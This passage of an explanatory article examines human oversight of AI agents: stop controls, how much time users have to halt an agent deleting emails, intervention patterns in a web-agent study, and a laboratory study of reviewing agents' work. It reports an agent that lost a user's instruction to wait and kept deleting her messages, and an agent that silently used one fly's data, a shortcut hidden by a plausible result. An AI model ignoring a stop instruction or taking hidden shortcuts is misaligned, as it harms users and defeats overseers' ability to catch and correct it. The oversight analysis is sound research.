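Users also have to be able to use the stop control under pressure. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels what the model is generating, but Anthropic lists a different key combination for ending background sub-agents, which users must press twice within three seconds. In the terminal version of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, pressing Esc once during a run only shows a reminder. A second press within half a second cancels the operation, unless the user has queued messages, in which case it removes the latest one. Someone who queued the message "stop" and then pressed Esc twice would therefore delete that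 message while the agent kept running.

These designs prevent accidental cancellations, which can waste hours of work. But when an agent can delete email, stopping it by accident usually does much less harm than stopping it too late, so a single large button would be safer.

### How much time the user has

A stop prevents harm only if it meets this condition, with all times measured from the first sign on the screen:

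time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the irreversible action

An agent that deletes messages one by one will delete some before anyone can react, but stopping it quickly still saves the rest. Suppose an agent permanently deletes one message per second from an inbox of 600. The user notices after 20 seconds and takes another 10 to decide to stop it. The last column shows what happens if the software holds each deletion for 60 seconds and stopping the agent cancels the deletions still waiting.

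| How the run stops | Total time | Messages lost | Lost with a 60-second hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user presses an enforced stop on the phone, which takes 2 seconds | 32 s | 32 | 0 |
| The model obeys a message after finishing a command that deletes 100 emails | 100 s | 100 | 40 |
| The user sends messages in vain for 3 minutes, then takes 30 seconds to reach the computer | 240 s | 240 | 180 |
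| The model reads the message only when the run ends | 600 s | 600 | 540 |

The hold prevents all the damage when the user can stop the agent quickly, but only a quarter of it when the user has to run to the computer. Deleting ten emails per command instead of 100 would also help, because a model that complied with a stop request would then do so within about ten seconds.

An undo function gives the user much more time to act. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so if the agent only moved them there, the user could recover all 600 even in the slowest case. Yue's agent wrote about trashing the messages, so she may have been able to get many of them back. But undo works only if users notice what is missing, and it helps little if the agent can also empty the trash.

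With a draft, the agent lists the deletions it proposes, and the software carries out none of them until the user approves. The user can take as long as they need, but still has to read the list. Someone who approves 600 deletions without looking loses the same emails, and most people in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command when shown an approval prompt.

Without such protections, the user has less time to stop a faster agent. At ten deletions per second, it would delete 320 emails before even the 32-second stop. If a single command permanently empties the inbox, only a check before it runs can prevent the loss.

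Noticing a problem can also take much longer than 20 seconds. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A better display can help the user notice a problem and decide what to do sooner, but it doesn't make the stop take effect sooner. If the user can't stop the agent before it finishes, the display can only show them the damage. Yue's display was still useful, because she saw what the agent was doing and went to the computer while it was working. OpenClaw now shows most tool messages in the chat only if the user has turned on a setting for more detail. Someone without that setting would have a better way to stop the agent than Yue had, but might not know they needed to use it.

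### How often people step in

Most interventions are less dramatic. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 20 tasks each. Half were standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks and over 4,200 actions by people and the agent.

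The agent took 12 to 13 seconds per step on average, so people often had time to react before the next one. They stepped in when it chose the wrong item, got stuck in a loop or struggled with a drop-down menu. They also intervened when they realised they had left something out of the request, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy. Some stopped the agent early to avoid mistakes they couldn't undo, particularly on tasks they'd had to repeat because of earlier errors.

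The researchers grouped people by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they did it and whether they handed control back:

| Pattern | When people step in | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | Leave nearly all the work to the agent |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Take turns with the agent |
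| Collaborative | At selected points, and earlier | Make a short correction and hand control back |

A live display offers little protection to hands-off users, no matter how fast the agent stops when told to. But the four groups are only a rough description, because the researchers told their software to divide the 20 people into four.

The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile with its averages per task. The totals are 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human ones, which would mean that people took 35% of the steps, but the averages imply only about 16%.

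Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could pause at those moments. Their best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as a model that never predicts an intervention, although it did identify some interventions. Sixteen people who used an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the version without it. But the models are trained on users' past interventions, so the agent may not pause before the kinds of errors that people usually miss.

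In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users had completed roughly 750 sessions before they let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users could object by denying approval, so they had less need to interrupt. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default on most plans, and people who start with those checks may behave differently. Neither Anthropic's figures nor CowCorpus shows how often people intervened too late.

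### A laboratory where the errors were hard to see

Yue could see the problem but not stop it. Scientists at a computational biology laboratory had the opposite difficulty, according to a study by Passi and Singh for Data & Society, a research institute. The scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. They examine the agents' results and records afterwards instead of watching them continuously.

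In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all of them.

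Suppose three flies move at average speeds of 8, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. The group average is 12, so an agent that measures only the second fly gets the right answer by luck. If the third fly moves at 28 instead, the group average rises to 16, but the agent still reports 12. A stop button would not have helped the scientists, because nothing in the result gave them a reason to press it.

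Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight. The two cases fail in different places:

| Component | What it requires | Yue's inbox | The fruit flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | Yue did not expect the agent to lose her instruction | The scientists knew the correct method |
| Observation | Seeing and understanding the agent's actions | Yue saw the commands and the comments | The result hid the shortcut |
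| Control | Limits on what the agent may do | Yue had only asked it to wait | The scientists set the task, but the agent chose its own method |
| Intervention | Correcting or stopping the agent in time | Yue had to reach the computer | The scientists could reject the result after reviewing the record |

Passi and Singh argue that developers often add pause buttons and approval prompts without making sure that users know enough, and can see enough, to use them. They recommend showing users the few signs that would reveal a serious problem, instead of every action. Their criticism fits the laboratory studies better than Yue's case, in which Yue could see the deletions but couldn't stop them.

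The laboratory's lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, had such a sign for a task about how flies walk. The agent had to label when a leg was on the ground and when it was moving through the air. Ryo plotted the positions of a left and a right leg over a couple of seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines rose and fell together, something had already gone wrong. Ryo could check this at a glance before the agent used the data for anything else.

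This is a promising model for a live display, but Passi and Singh did not test whether people catch more errors with it. They studied specialists whose job was to look for agents' mistakes. Even a good plot can fail to show a mistake. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0, and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the two lines still alternate and the plot looks normal. To catch that error, the scientists would have to compare some of the labels with the video.
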